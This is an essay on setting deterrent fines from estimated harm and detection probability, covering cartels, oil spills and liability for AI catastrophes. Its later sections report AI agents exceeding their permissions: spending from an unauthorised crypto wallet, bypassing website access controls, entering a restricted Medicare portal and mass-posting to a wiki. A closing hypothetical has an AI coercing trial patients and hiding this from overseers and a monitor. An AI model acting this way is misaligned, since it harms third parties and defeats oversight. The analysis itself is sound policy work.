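The figure leaves out the 11 deaths and the losses of fishing businesses and hotels, which made separate claims. At $14.1 million each, the deaths would add $155 million, less than 1% of the survey's total. The share is so low because a small payment from each of 113 million households adds up to far more than the value of 11 statistical lives.

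BP settled the government's case in 2016 for $20.8 billion. Of that, $8.8 billion was for natural resources, about half the survey's figure. The reasoning behind the settlement is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the survey influenced it.

### Errors that change decisions

An error in h changes a decision only when the offender's gain lies between the estimate and the true value, so even a large error can be harmless. In the invented example at the start, BP saved $300,000 by skipping the cement log and did $1 million of expected harm, assuming a blowout would cost other people $10 billion. If the true cost were $30 billion, the expected harm would be $3 million, and BP should still have run the log. Skipping it would have been right only if a blowout cost less than $3 billion.

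Polinsky and Shavell used this point in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim or the Gain to the Injurer?* (1994) to defend fines based on harm. Suppose the company saves $3 million by skipping a safety test, which causes $5 million of expected harm to others. If the regulator underestimates the harm by 20%, the expected fine is $4 million, and the company still runs the test. If the regulator instead tries to take away the company's gain but estimates it at $2.9 million, the company skips the test because it comes out $100,000 ahead. An error of about 3% then leads to $5 million of expected harm, and the company would skip the test even if the harm were $500 million. Overestimating the gain would prevent this, but it would also stop some companies whose gains exceed the harm.

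In *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* (1996), Kaplow and Shavell argue that how precisely courts should measure harm depends on what the injurer knew when it decided how careful to be. Suppose a leak from a chemical tank does either $5 million or $15 million of harm, depending on the wind that day. The company cannot know the wind in advance, so it plans for the average of $10 million. A court that always awarded $10 million would give it the same incentive as a court that measured every leak exactly, and would save money on expert witnesses.

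But suppose the harm is $15 million because the tank is near a town, or $5 million because it is in a desert. The company knows this when it buys the tank. If the court awards $10 million everywhere, companies will spend too little on safety near towns and too much in deserts. If a company doesn't know the risks, accurate damages also give it a reason to investigate them before it acts.

Weil makes a similar argument for having juries estimate catastrophic risk. He told AXRP that juries do not have to be precise, because developers will expect to pay about the right amount as long as awards roughly track the risk and are not biased in one direction.

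This is correct for modest errors but less reassuring for very large ones. If half of juries would put the harm at a tenth of its true value and half at ten times its true value, the average award would be about five times too high, even though the errors may sound unbiased. A developer's limited wealth has the opposite effect, making its expected payment too low. If the correct award is $10 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $19 billion, the average award is correct, but a developer that can pay only $12 billion expects to pay $6.5 billion.

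A tenfold error can affect both how carefully a developer works and whether it releases a system at all. Suppose that releasing a system is worth $400 million to its developer and would do $200 million of expected harm to other people. Safety work costing $30 million would cut the expected harm to $50 million. The table shows what happens if the developer has to pay for the harm as the state estimates it. (All the figures are invented, and the system brings no benefits to outsiders.)

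| Estimate of the harm | Expected charge without safety work | Expected charge with safety work | What the developer does | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the truth | $20 million | $5 million | Releases without the work | $200 million |
| Correct | $200 million | $50 million | Does the work and releases | $320 million |
| Ten times the truth | $2 billion | $500 million | Does not release | None |

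The low estimate costs society $120 million, and the high one $320 million. Smaller errors cost nothing, because the developer would make the right choice with any estimate from just over a fifth to about seven times the true harm.

In this example the overestimate does more damage, because the system is worth much more than the harm it does. But the worst possible outcomes come from underestimates. If the state overestimates the harm, the most society can lose is the value of the activity that the charge prevents. If it underestimates the harm tenfold, an activity worth $400 million will go ahead when its estimated harm is just under $400 million, even though its true harm is almost $4 billion. The net loss is then nearly $3.6 billion. With a thousandfold underestimate, it could approach $400 billion. When errors could be that large, it is safer to guess high, unless the activity brings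 other people benefits on a similar scale.

### The price of a small chance of extinction

Estimates of the harm from a catastrophe caused by AI could plausibly be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The website Extinction Bounties proposes fines and rewards to deter dangerous AI development. Its article *How large should an extinction bounty be?* applies Hanson's version of the rule to human extinction. It multiplies the 8.2 billion people alive in April 2025 by $10 million per life, a round number close to the values US agencies use, and then by the chance of extinction.

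| Added chance of extinction | Expected harm | Expected harm per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $82 billion | $10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.2 trillion | $1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $82 trillion | $10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $820 trillion | $100,000 |

These are figures for h, so the fine would be larger still after dividing by the probability of detection.

The last column shows that the method works for small risks and starts to fail for large ones. A 1-in-a-million chance of extinction exposes each person to a 1-in-a-million chance of death, and the value of a statistical life is meant for risks that small. Most Americans could reasonably pay $10 to remove it. Few people could pay $100,000 to remove a 1-in-100 risk, however much they wanted to. EPA notes that its rules typically change a person's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, so the rows for larger risks apply the method well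 outside its usual range.

The result is presented as a lower bound because it leaves out future generations. It is a lower bound if every living person's life is valued at $10 million, but that figure is based on what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death, and average income worldwide is roughly a sixth of the American level. If the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income, as the health department assumes when it updates its figure, the first row falls from $82 billion to about $14 billion. Many people would object to valuing lives by income, and US agencies do not do it within the United States. The choice changes the estimate by a factor of about six, while moving from the first row to the third changes it by a factor of a thousand.

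The author does not recommend fines this large. The author thinks a fine of $1 million for each time someone is caught developing frontier AI would put off people choosing a career, especially if others could report them again the next day. This may well be true, but it supports a fine that stops everyone, like Bentham's, rather than one based on the expected harm in the table.

### How far estimates of the probability differ

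*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers on this question. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, wording the question differently for different groups. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was about three times as high. Another group estimated the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so the second median should not have been higher. This suggests that many respondents did not have firm estimates in mind.

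The difference between the median and the mean matters for a fine because expected harm depends on the mean. A few people who answer 80% or 90% can raise the mean considerably without changing the median.

Forecasters with good records on other subjects tend to give lower numbers. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues describe a tournament they ran in which 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests) debated and revised their estimates. The AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

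In a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Weeks of discussion did little to narrow the gap. All these answers date from 2022 and 2023, and AI systems have become far more capable since then.

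None of these percentages can be used directly in the formula, because they estimate the risk from all AI development over many decades. A fine has to reflect the risk that one developer added by training or releasing one system. Weil made this distinction when he told AXRP that the question for a jury is what the people who trained and deployed a particular system should have thought its risk was.

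Suppose that 1,000 releases contribute equally to the risk of extinction, and that each life is valued at $10 million. If the total risk is 0.12%, as the sceptics estimate, each release does $98 billion of expected harm. If it is 20%, each does $16.4 trillion. The equal division is crude, since a few of the most capable systems probably account for most of the danger. But even the sceptics' figure implies a charge that would make many releases unprofitable. This is mostly because the world's population is valued at $82 quadrillion, so the conclusion would hold even if the risk were much smaller than the sceptics believe.

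Weil's proposal also covers catastrophes that kill far fewer people, where the sums are smaller but just as sensitive to the probability. A $1 trillion catastrophe has an expected harm of $2 billion if its probability is 0.2%, and $200 million if its probability is 0.02%.

### What reducing the risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones instead considers how much a country should be willing to spend to reduce the risk. He again starts from a value of about $10 million per life. Removing a 1% risk of death would then be worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. Spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of national income every year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. Most versions of Jones's fuller model justify spending at least 1% of national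 income a year, or roughly $300 billion for the United States, even without counting future generations.

Jones compares spending on AI risk with the response to the Covid-19 pandemic. In the paper's March 2025 version, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The comparison makes large spending on AI risk look less strange, but it suggests a much lower value of life than the official values. At $10 million per life, removing a 0.3% risk would have been worth $30,000 per person, but 4% of output was only around $3,000 per person. Part of the difference may be that Covid mostly killed older people and that the spending could not remove the whole risk. Still, charges based on Americans' behaviour in the pandemic would be smaller than charges based on the official values.

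Jones has also calculated how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. In slides from November, Jones (2025) gives a cutoff of 33% under logarithmic utility, which assumes that every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If extra income loses its value faster than that, which many economists think is more realistic, the cutoff falls to 2% or less, because people who are already rich gain little from another television and have a great deal to lose by dying. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, the acceptable risk would rise to about 25%, even under one of the more cautious assumptions.

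These cutoffs are based on benefits to everyone, including a general fall in death rates that no developer could charge for. A very large fine could therefore stop a system that would be worthwhile under Jones's model.

### Where a number could come from

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* proposes building the estimate from tests. Evaluators list specific ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they estimate the probability that the system is capable of it, the probability that it would do it if capable, and the harm that would follow. They multiply these three numbers, then add up the results for the whole list. As an invented example, suppose a system has a 10% chance of being able to help build a particular biological weapon, a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving that help if it can, and the attack would do $1 trillion of harm. This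 would add $100 million to the total. Weil describes the total as a lower bound, since there may be dangers that nobody thought to test.

Small probabilities are also hard to test directly. If a system behaves safely in 1,000 independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real use. A system that could tell it was being tested might also behave better than it would after release. Evaluations are therefore more useful for showing that a danger exists than that it is tiny.

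In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes surveying experts instead. The government would cover developers' liability for the largest catastrophes and charge them a fee based on the risk estimated in the survey. The experts would include the developers, who have a reason to give low answers. To discourage this, Trout would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and earns more if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. Under certain assumptions, respondents then earn the most by answering honestly.

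With this method, nobody has to wait for a catastrophe to find out who was right. But it rewards people for reporting what they believe, and honest experts already disagree by a factor of more than 100. The fee would depend heavily on whom the government invited and on whether it used the mean or the median.

Insurance premiums could provide another estimate. An insurer loses its own money if it sets the price too low, so it has a strong reason to study the risk. However, it pays only up to the policy's limit, and Weil told AXRP that current policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss above that limit, the premium must include $10 million for it, whether the loss would be $20 billion or $20 trillion. Premiums can therefore help estimate the harm from moderate disasters, but they contain almost no information about how bad the worst ones would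 be.

### Whether a safety rule needs a less exact estimate

Critics of Weil's proposal can reasonably say that a court should not order a company to pay billions of dollars based on such estimates. Weil agrees that they are hard to make but replies that every other policy needs them too. A regulator who requires a safety measure, or a donor who pays for one, has at least implicitly judged that the risk is large enough to justify the cost. Weil adds that regulators must judge this before anything goes wrong, while a jury can look at how a particular system failed.

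The point about timing is weaker than it looks, because Weil also says that the jury should estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the developer trained or released the system, and should not raise or lower the probability because an accident later happened. The jury can still use the failure to learn what the developer knew or should have known, and to identify dangers to examine. But if it follows these instructions, it has to set aside much of what it has learned.

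In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared charging firms for pollution with limiting how much they emit. In his basic model, uncertainty about the harm alone gives neither method an advantage, because the regulator sets both the charge and the limit from the same estimate. One method does better than the other only when the regulator is uncertain about the firms' costs. On this view, a government that doesn't know how dangerous AI is will do no better by switching from charges to limits.

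For cheap precautions, though, a rule can work with a very rough estimate. Suppose a test costs $3 million and would halve the chance that a system causes human extinction. At $10 million per life, the test is worth its cost if that chance is greater than about 1 in 14 billion. The sceptics and the worried experts would nearly all agree to require it, even though they would set very different charges for releasing the system. A regulator who overestimates the danger wastes at most $3 million by requiring the test, whereas a court that makes the same mistake when charging for the whole risk may prevent a useful system from being released.

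A fine for skipping the test has the same advantage as a rule requiring it, since a developer can avoid an excessive fine by running the test. Exact estimates matter when a charge covers danger that the developer cannot remove at reasonable cost. They matter just as much when a regulator is deciding whether to ban a release or delay it for years, and Weil's reply holds in that case. A government could therefore require cheap precautions while experts still disagree about the risk, but it could not use the same rough estimate to decide whether a developer should release its system.

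## Estimating the chance of detection

Once a regulator has estimated the harm, the rule divides it by p, the probability of detection. The name is a little misleading, because p has to cover every step from noticing the violation to collecting the fine. After a chemical leak, for example, someone has to notice it, investigators have to trace it to the company responsible, and the regulator has to bring a case, prove it and collect the fine. The company pays nothing if any step fails, so p is the product of the five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

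| Step | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the leak | 50% | 50% |
| Investigators trace it to the company | 80% | 40% |
| The regulator brings a case | 75% | 30% |
| The regulator proves the case | 80% | 24% |
| The company pays the fine | 83% | 20% |

Dividing the $5 million harm by 20% gives a fine of $25 million. Each step has at least a 50% chance of success, but companies still pay nothing for four out of five leaks.

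The regulator's files show how often it brings cases, wins them and collects the money, but they don't include leaks that nobody noticed. If a leak does $5 million of harm, a regulator that estimated p only from the leaks it had traced would put it at 50% and set the fine at $10 million. If the true value of p is 20%, a company would expect to pay only $2 million.

Random inspections can sometimes fill this gap. If inspectors visit 200 of 10,000 factories at random and find 20 breaking a rule, about 1,000 factories are probably breaking it. An agency that fines 100 factories a year is then catching about a tenth of them. But this works only if inspectors can recognise the violation, which is hard with price-fixing because a price that competitors agreed on looks much like one they set separately.

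### Price-fixing cartels

Economists have nevertheless tried to estimate p for cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. Many of the estimates use a method that Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard published in 1991. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, explains the intuition: if most of the cartels that the authorities catch had lasted only a short time, the authorities are probably catching cartels quickly. The model assumes that a cartel faces the same chance of ending in every year of its life. If cartels last L years on average, the chance in any one year is:

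1 − e^(−1/L)

Bryant and Eckard estimated that the American authorities caught between 13% and 17% of price-fixing cartels a year from 1961 to 1988. If cartels last an average of seven years before they are caught, the chance of detection is about 13% a year.

*Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) applies the same method to 44 cartels that Peru's competition authority, Indecopi, punished between 1992 and 2024. These cartels lasted 3.5 years on average, which gives a 25% chance of detection a year, with a range of 18% to 31%. The earlier studies it reviews, covering the United States, the European Union and Spain, give figures between 10% and 23%. Galano and García Oré also tested the assumption that a cartel's age doesn't affect its chance of detection and could not reject it, although a test on 44 cartels could easily miss a moderate effect.

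The main objection is that researchers can measure only the cartels that the authorities caught. Cartels that escape are probably better hidden, so the true chance of detection is lower. Cartels also end for other reasons, such as a quarrel between members, and the model counts these endings as detections if the authorities later find the evidence. Galano and García Oré therefore treat their 25% as an upper bound.

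The results also show how indirect the method is. The estimated chance of detection is 61% a year for cartels punished under Peru's competition law of 1991 and 17% for those punished under the law of 2008. Yet cartel members confessed in return for lighter treatment only under the later law, and their confessions should have made detection easier. The estimate fell because the cartels that Indecopi punished under the later law had lasted longer, and confessions may have exposed those older, more stable cartels. An authority that became better at finding old cartels could therefore appear to have become worse at finding cartels in general.

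Ormosi estimates the chance of detection with a method biologists use to count fish, which does not depend on how long cartels last. The biologists catch some fish from a lake, mark them and put them back. If they mark 100 fish, and 10 of the next 50 they catch have marks, the lake probably holds about 500. Ormosi treats companies that the European Commission has caught in a cartel as marked. If the Commission caught a company in 1990 and again in 1994, it could presumably have caught the company in the years between, so those years count as misses.

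The sample contains 492 companies from 110 cases, and the Commission caught 94 of the companies more than once. The estimated chance of detection was below 20% in all but three years between 1985 and 2005, and often below 10%. For the version published in 2014, Ormosi extended the data to 588 companies and to 2009. This method still provides no direct evidence about companies the Commission has never caught, so it too gives an upper bound.

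All these figures are for a single year, but a fine usually covers everything a cartel has done. Suppose a cartel plans to run for six years, does the same harm each year, and has a 15% chance of detection each year until it stops. The authorities then have a 1 − 0.85⁶, or 62%, chance of catching it, and they can fine it for the earlier undetected years too. A fine of 2.2 times the harm done so far would make the expected fine equal to the expected harm. Dividing by the annual 15% would instead give a fine of 6.7 times the harm.

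This matters for judging the fines set by Indecopi, which divides a cartel's illegal profits by p. It has used an average p of 54%, which multiplies the profits by 1.9. By the same arithmetic as before, Galano and García Oré's figure of 25% a year implies a multiple of 2.2 if the cartel plans to run for three years and 1.6 if it plans to run for five. They say that, at face value, their figure suggests the fines are too low to deter, but 1.9 falls between these multiples. Indecopi's 54% therefore looks reasonable if 25% is correct, and too high if many cartels escape entirely.

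Other work suggests that many do. Davies and Ormosi estimate that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones, so the authorities find at most a third of the harm. In *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi use evidence from legal cartels to approximate the harm cartels would do without enforcement. They find that, even on conservative assumptions, enforcement deters at least half of that harm, or seven times as much as the authorities detect. On those figures, for every $14 million of potential harm, enforcement deters $7 million, the authorities detect $1 million, and $6 million goes undetected. The authorities would then find a seventh of the harm that cartels actually do.

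### Craswell's toxic leak

The law professor Richard Craswell argues in *Deterrence and Damages* (1999) that p usually depends on how the offender behaves, and so isn't the fixed number assumed so far, which the regulator only has to discover. He gives the example of a firm with a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. The firm can change its operations so that a leak would do $5 million of damage, with the risk still at 1%. The change cuts the expected harm from $60,000 to $50,000, so it is worth making if it costs less than $10,000. The law gives the firm the right incentive if the change also cuts its expected payments by exactly $10,000.

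| Penalty | Chance of punishment, before and after the change | Payment if punished, before and after | Expected payment, before and after | Reward for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain damages | 25%, 25% | $6 million, $5 million | $15,000, $12,500 | $2,500 |
| Four times damages | 25%, 25% | $24 million, $20 million | $60,000, $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Plain damages | 25%, 10% | $6 million, $5 million | $15,000, $5,000 | $10,000 |
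| Four times damages | 25%, 10% | $24 million, $20 million | $60,000, $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Damages divided by each firm's own chance | 25%, 10% | $24 million, $50 million | $60,000, $50,000 | $10,000 |

If the chance of punishment is 25% whatever the firm does, plain damages are too weak and a multiplier of four corrects them, as the standard rule implies. But suppose the change also cuts the chance of punishment to 10%, perhaps because regulators spend less time on smaller leaks. The firm now has an extra reason to make the change, and in this example plain damages happen to give exactly the right incentive. A multiplier of four would make the change worth $40,000 to the firm, so it would spend up to that much to save other people $10,000.

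The standard rule still works if the court recalculates the multiplier for each defendant. A firm that has not made the change pays four times its damages, or $24 million, and one that has pays ten times, or $50 million. The better-behaved firm therefore pays more than twice as much for a smaller leak, which would be hard to explain to a jury. Craswell compares the increase to a tax on improvement, which cancels the excessive reward that the lower chance of punishment would otherwise give.

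The best fixed multiplier depends on how much the change lowers the chance of punishment. If the chance falls from 25% to 20%, the best multiplier is two. If it falls to 5%, the best multiplier is 0.8, so the firm pays less than the harm it did. Craswell concludes that dividing by p is almost never the only way to get the right amount of deterrence.

The chance of punishment often varies with behaviour. A police officer is more likely to stop a car going 30 miles an hour over the limit than one going five over, although a driver's speed doesn't affect whether a police car is at the roadside. Victims with large losses are more likely to sue. Under negligence, but not strict liability, a careful defendant is also more likely to win in court.

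Craswell's criticism is stronger against fixed multipliers, such as the triple damages that American courts award in antitrust cases, than against the formula itself. In his example, plain damages lead the firm to take the right precautions, but a firm that has taken them expects to pay only $5,000 for an activity that does $50,000 of expected harm. If the activity earns the firm $20,000, it will carry on, although it should stop. Only the recalculated multiplier makes the firm expect to pay the full $50,000. To choose the right fixed multiplier, a regulator has to know how the chance of punishment changes with a firm's precautions, which is no easier to measure than p.

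### What offenders believe and what they hide

Offenders respond to the chance of punishment they perceive, which may be quite different from the real one. If a company faces a 20% chance of a $25 million fine for $5 million of harm, but thinks the chance is 5%, it expects to pay only $1.25 million. It will then skip a $3 million safety test that would prevent the harm, even though the regulator has set the fine correctly. A company that thinks the chance is 40% expects to pay $10 million, and may spend $8 million on a test that prevents $5 million of harm.

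A regulator could instead divide the harm by the perceived chance, but companies will disagree about that chance, so no single fine can suit them all. Polinsky and Shavell point out that beliefs may also be slow to reflect changes in the actual chance. If an agency hires more inspectors and companies do not notice for several years, the extra inspections deter nobody in the meantime. Inaccurate beliefs are also a problem for Becker's policy of rare, enormous fines. Few managers could tell a 0.2% chance of detection from a 0.02% chance, but the same fine has ten times the expected value at 0.2%.

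Offenders can also lower the real chance of detection by hiding what they did, and a larger fine gives them more reason to hide it. The economist Arun Malik modelled this in 1990. Craswell cites the model because it runs against the pattern in his leak example. The worst offenders may try hardest to hide their offences, and so face a lower chance of punishment.

Suppose that a company skips a test that would prevent $5 million of expected harm, and has a 20% chance of having to pay a fine. It can cut the chance to 10% by spending $1 million on concealment, and to 5% by spending $4 million in all. The table shows its cheapest choice at each level of fine. (These figures are invented.)

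| Fine | Expected fine if it hides nothing | Spending on concealment | Expected fine after concealment | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1 million | None | $1 million | $1 million |
| $25 million | $5 million | $1 million | $2.5 million | $3.5 million |
| $50 million | $10 million | $1 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| $100 million | $20 million | $4 million | $5 million | $9 million |

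With a $25 million fine, a company that could save $4 million by skipping the test should run it, since the expected fine is $5 million. But if the company hides the evidence, the cost of hiding it and the expected fine total only $3.5 million, so it skips the test. Society then suffers $5 million of expected harm and loses another $1 million in wasted effort, while the company saves $4 million. Doubling the fine would stop this company, but one that saves $8 million would still skip the test and hide the evidence. Becker's argument for very large fines leaves out the effort wasted on hiding evidence.

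Offenders can also hide their wealth to avoid paying a fine. Polinsky and Shavell report that the same formula then applies to lying about one's wealth, so the penalty for the lie should be the original fine divided by the chance of an audit. If a company falsely claims that it cannot pay a $2 million fine, and auditors check one such claim in four, the penalty for the lie should be $8 million. The state could use the same method to set a separate fine for companies that destroy records.

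### A lower fine for those who confess

A cheaper way around these problems is to have offenders report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that the state can do this with almost no loss of deterrence. Suppose the fine is $25 million and the chance of having to pay it is 20%, so a company that breaks the law expects to pay $5 million. If the state accepts $4.9 million from any company that confesses, a risk-neutral offender will confess, because it saves $100,000 on average. Breaking the law then costs a company $4.9 million instead of $5 million, a difference that will rarely change its decision to break the law or obey it.

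The state saves money because it no longer has to search for the companies that confess. Suppose 40 of 100 companies skip a safety test, and the agency inspects a random fifth of all companies at $200,000 per inspection. Its 20 inspections cost $4 million. If the 40 confess, it needs to inspect only a fifth of the other 60, which costs $2.4 million. Risk-averse companies also benefit from confessing, since they pay a known amount. Polinsky and Shavell add that an early report can limit the damage, for example by letting crews contain an oil spill.

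Oddly, the inspectors visit only companies that have obeyed the law. Companies confess only because they fear those inspections, but a government might be tempted to cut the budget of an agency that never finds anything. If the chance of having to pay fell to 10%, a company that kept quiet would expect to pay $2.5 million, so none would pay $4.9 million to confess. The same would happen if companies merely believed the chance had fallen.

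The offer also has to end when an investigation begins. Otherwise a company could keep quiet until it learned that an employee had gone to the regulator, then confess and pay a fifth of the fine.

Peru's experience suggests that confession has to reduce the whole punishment, not only the fine. In 1996 Peru began to excuse cartel members from fines if they gave evidence, but they could still be criminally prosecuted. According to Galano and García Oré, nobody applied under that law. A 2008 law removed the criminal penalties, and companies made 27 applications between 2012 and 2022. Criminal penalties may not be the only reason for the difference, but the theory predicts this pattern. A company that confesses may also face lawsuits from victims and lose customers, so the discount has to be large enough to cover these costs too.

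### Evidence inside AI companies

Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders know what they have done, but a company may not know what its AI agents have done. These agents are systems that carry out tasks, such as browsing websites and writing code, with little supervision. After a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI began publishing a list of cases in which its agents had misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini 2026) reported that the list had reached 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June. The four cases added most recently all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

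In one of the four cases, a model paid for something during a test with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. This happened on June 26, and OpenAI discovered it in September. In another, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A second AI system that OpenAI was using to grade the model's work marked some of the responses as correct. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included questions about whether the action was permitted or ethical. The wallet's owner might have noticed the missing money, but only OpenAI had the text that explained how it went missing.

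A model also entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that this happened on June 18 and that OpenAI notified the agency responsible on September 10, twelve weeks later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by September 26 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

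Outsiders sometimes find cases themselves. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI had not publicly disclosed the episode. The researchers could reconstruct it because the agents had written on a public site that kept its edit history. They would have had much less evidence if the agents had only copied files from a private database.

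Nobody can calculate p from these disclosures, just as nobody can tell how many cartels exist from a list of convicted ones. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection that relies mostly on public reporting, includes 21 cases from documents that the AI company Anthropic published about its own models. It warns that companies may have missed or failed to report much more severe cases. Ormosi's method could help if outsiders independently found more cases. If they found ten, and the company had already recorded six of them, its monitoring would probably be catching about 60% of cases of that kind. The figure for other cases would be lower, because cases that leave public traces are easier for everyone to find.

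OpenAI's disclosures were voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting such misbehaviour. The company started its list after the Hugging Face hack, and acknowledged the wiki episode the day after the researchers published their report. The timing fits the theory that companies report more when they expect others to find out anyway, although two episodes at one company are weak evidence.

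Employees can also take evidence outside a company. OpenAI's policy prohibits retaliation against staff who raise concerns, and a government could go further by paying informers. But employees can report only what they or the company's monitoring have noticed. Problems may become harder to notice, since the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before in the company's tests, according to Fortune.

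A developer may also have reason not to look for incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, reporting deadlines in the European Union's code for AI providers start when the provider becomes aware of an incident. A developer that doesn't find an incident therefore has no deadline to report it. Fines can also discourage monitoring, because better monitoring reduces the harm but produces evidence against the developer. In Craswell's example, by contrast, better behaviour makes punishment less likely.

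Using his figures, suppose that better monitoring would cut the damage from a possible incident from $6 million to $5 million, with the risk still at 1%, but would raise the chance of punishment from 10% to 25%. With a fixed multiplier of four, the developer's expected payment rises from $24,000 to $50,000, so it is better off without the monitoring. If the court instead divides the damage by each developer's own chance of punishment, a developer held liable pays $60 million without the monitoring and $20 million with it. The expected payment then falls from $60,000 to $50,000, and this $10,000 saving equals the expected harm that the monitoring prevents. A court could not measure these chances precisely, but it could find out whether a developer kept full logs and let outsiders inspect them, and use a lower multiplier for developers that did.

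## Charging for a catastrophe that has not happened

A regulator could estimate the harm and the chance of detection perfectly and still fail to deter the worst accidents, because nobody could collect the fine. If an AI system caused human extinction, no one would be left to sue. Even a smaller disaster might stop the courts from working or bankrupt the developer.

Suppose a developer is about to release a system with a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion. The developer can pay at most $20 billion from its wealth and insurance combined. (According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurers could feasibly cover all or most of a loss that size.) If the developer pays only after a catastrophe, its expected payment is 0.2% of $20 billion, or $40 million. A $50 million precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm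 by $1 billion, but the developer would turn it down because it would save only $20 million in expected payments.

The developer also has no reason to limit a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway, as Weil points out. Cutting the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion would save it no money.

### Fining the act instead of the harm

The state can instead impose an act-based fine, which applies to the dangerous act whether or not harm follows. A harm-based fine applies only after harm occurs. If storing chemicals in a substandard tank raises the chance of a $10 million spill by one percentage point, the harm-based fine is $10 million after a spill, and the act-based fine is $100,000 for using the tank. Either fine, divided by the chance of detection, gives the company the right incentive if it can pay.

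Shavell compared act-based and harm-based fines in a 1993 article, and Polinsky and Shavell list four considerations for choosing between them. One is how much the offender owns. Suppose using a bad tank creates a 1% chance of $10 million in harm. A company worth $3 million could pay a $100,000 fine for using the tank, but not a $10 million fine if the harm occurred. Under the harm-based fine it would expect to pay 1% of $3 million, or $30,000, so it would use the bad tank whenever that saved more than $30,000. Risk aversion also favours act-based fines, because a small, likely payment is easier to bear than a small chance of ruin.

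Ease of detection can favour fining either the risky act or the harm it causes. Inspectors may find it easier to check how an oil shipper maintains its tanks than to discover which ship leaked. Police, however, miss most speeding but can usually find a driver who has hit someone. The choice also depends on how hard the expected harm is to estimate. Officials can measure the damage after a spill, but to fine a company for its tank before any spill, they have to work out how likely one was and how bad it would have been.

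For AI catastrophes, limited assets are a strong reason to prefer an act-based charge. The developer above could pay $2 billion when it released the system, but it could never pay $1 trillion after a catastrophe. Regulators can easily detect a public release, though not everything a company does with a system internally. The main obstacle is estimating the expected harm, because experts' estimates differ by a factor of more than 100.

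Trout's proposed fee, based on a survey of experts, is a charge of this kind. Any developer using more than a set amount of computing power would pay it for each training run. Trout criticises the fees that the US government charged nuclear plants for a similar guarantee. The government calculated each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, which gave operators a reason to limit the plant's size but not to take other precautions. Trout's own fee would depend on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, so it would have much the same fault unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions.

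### Damages for a near miss

Weil's proposal falls between the two kinds of fine. The developer pays only if its system harms someone, but the amount reflects the larger risk it took. The harm has to come from a near miss, an incident that does limited damage but shows that something far worse was possible.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the people in charge and from a less capable AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the patients ill, and they sue. The people who deployed the system could not have been confident that it would fail in this limited way. It might have hidden its misbehaviour until it had a chance to do something much worse.

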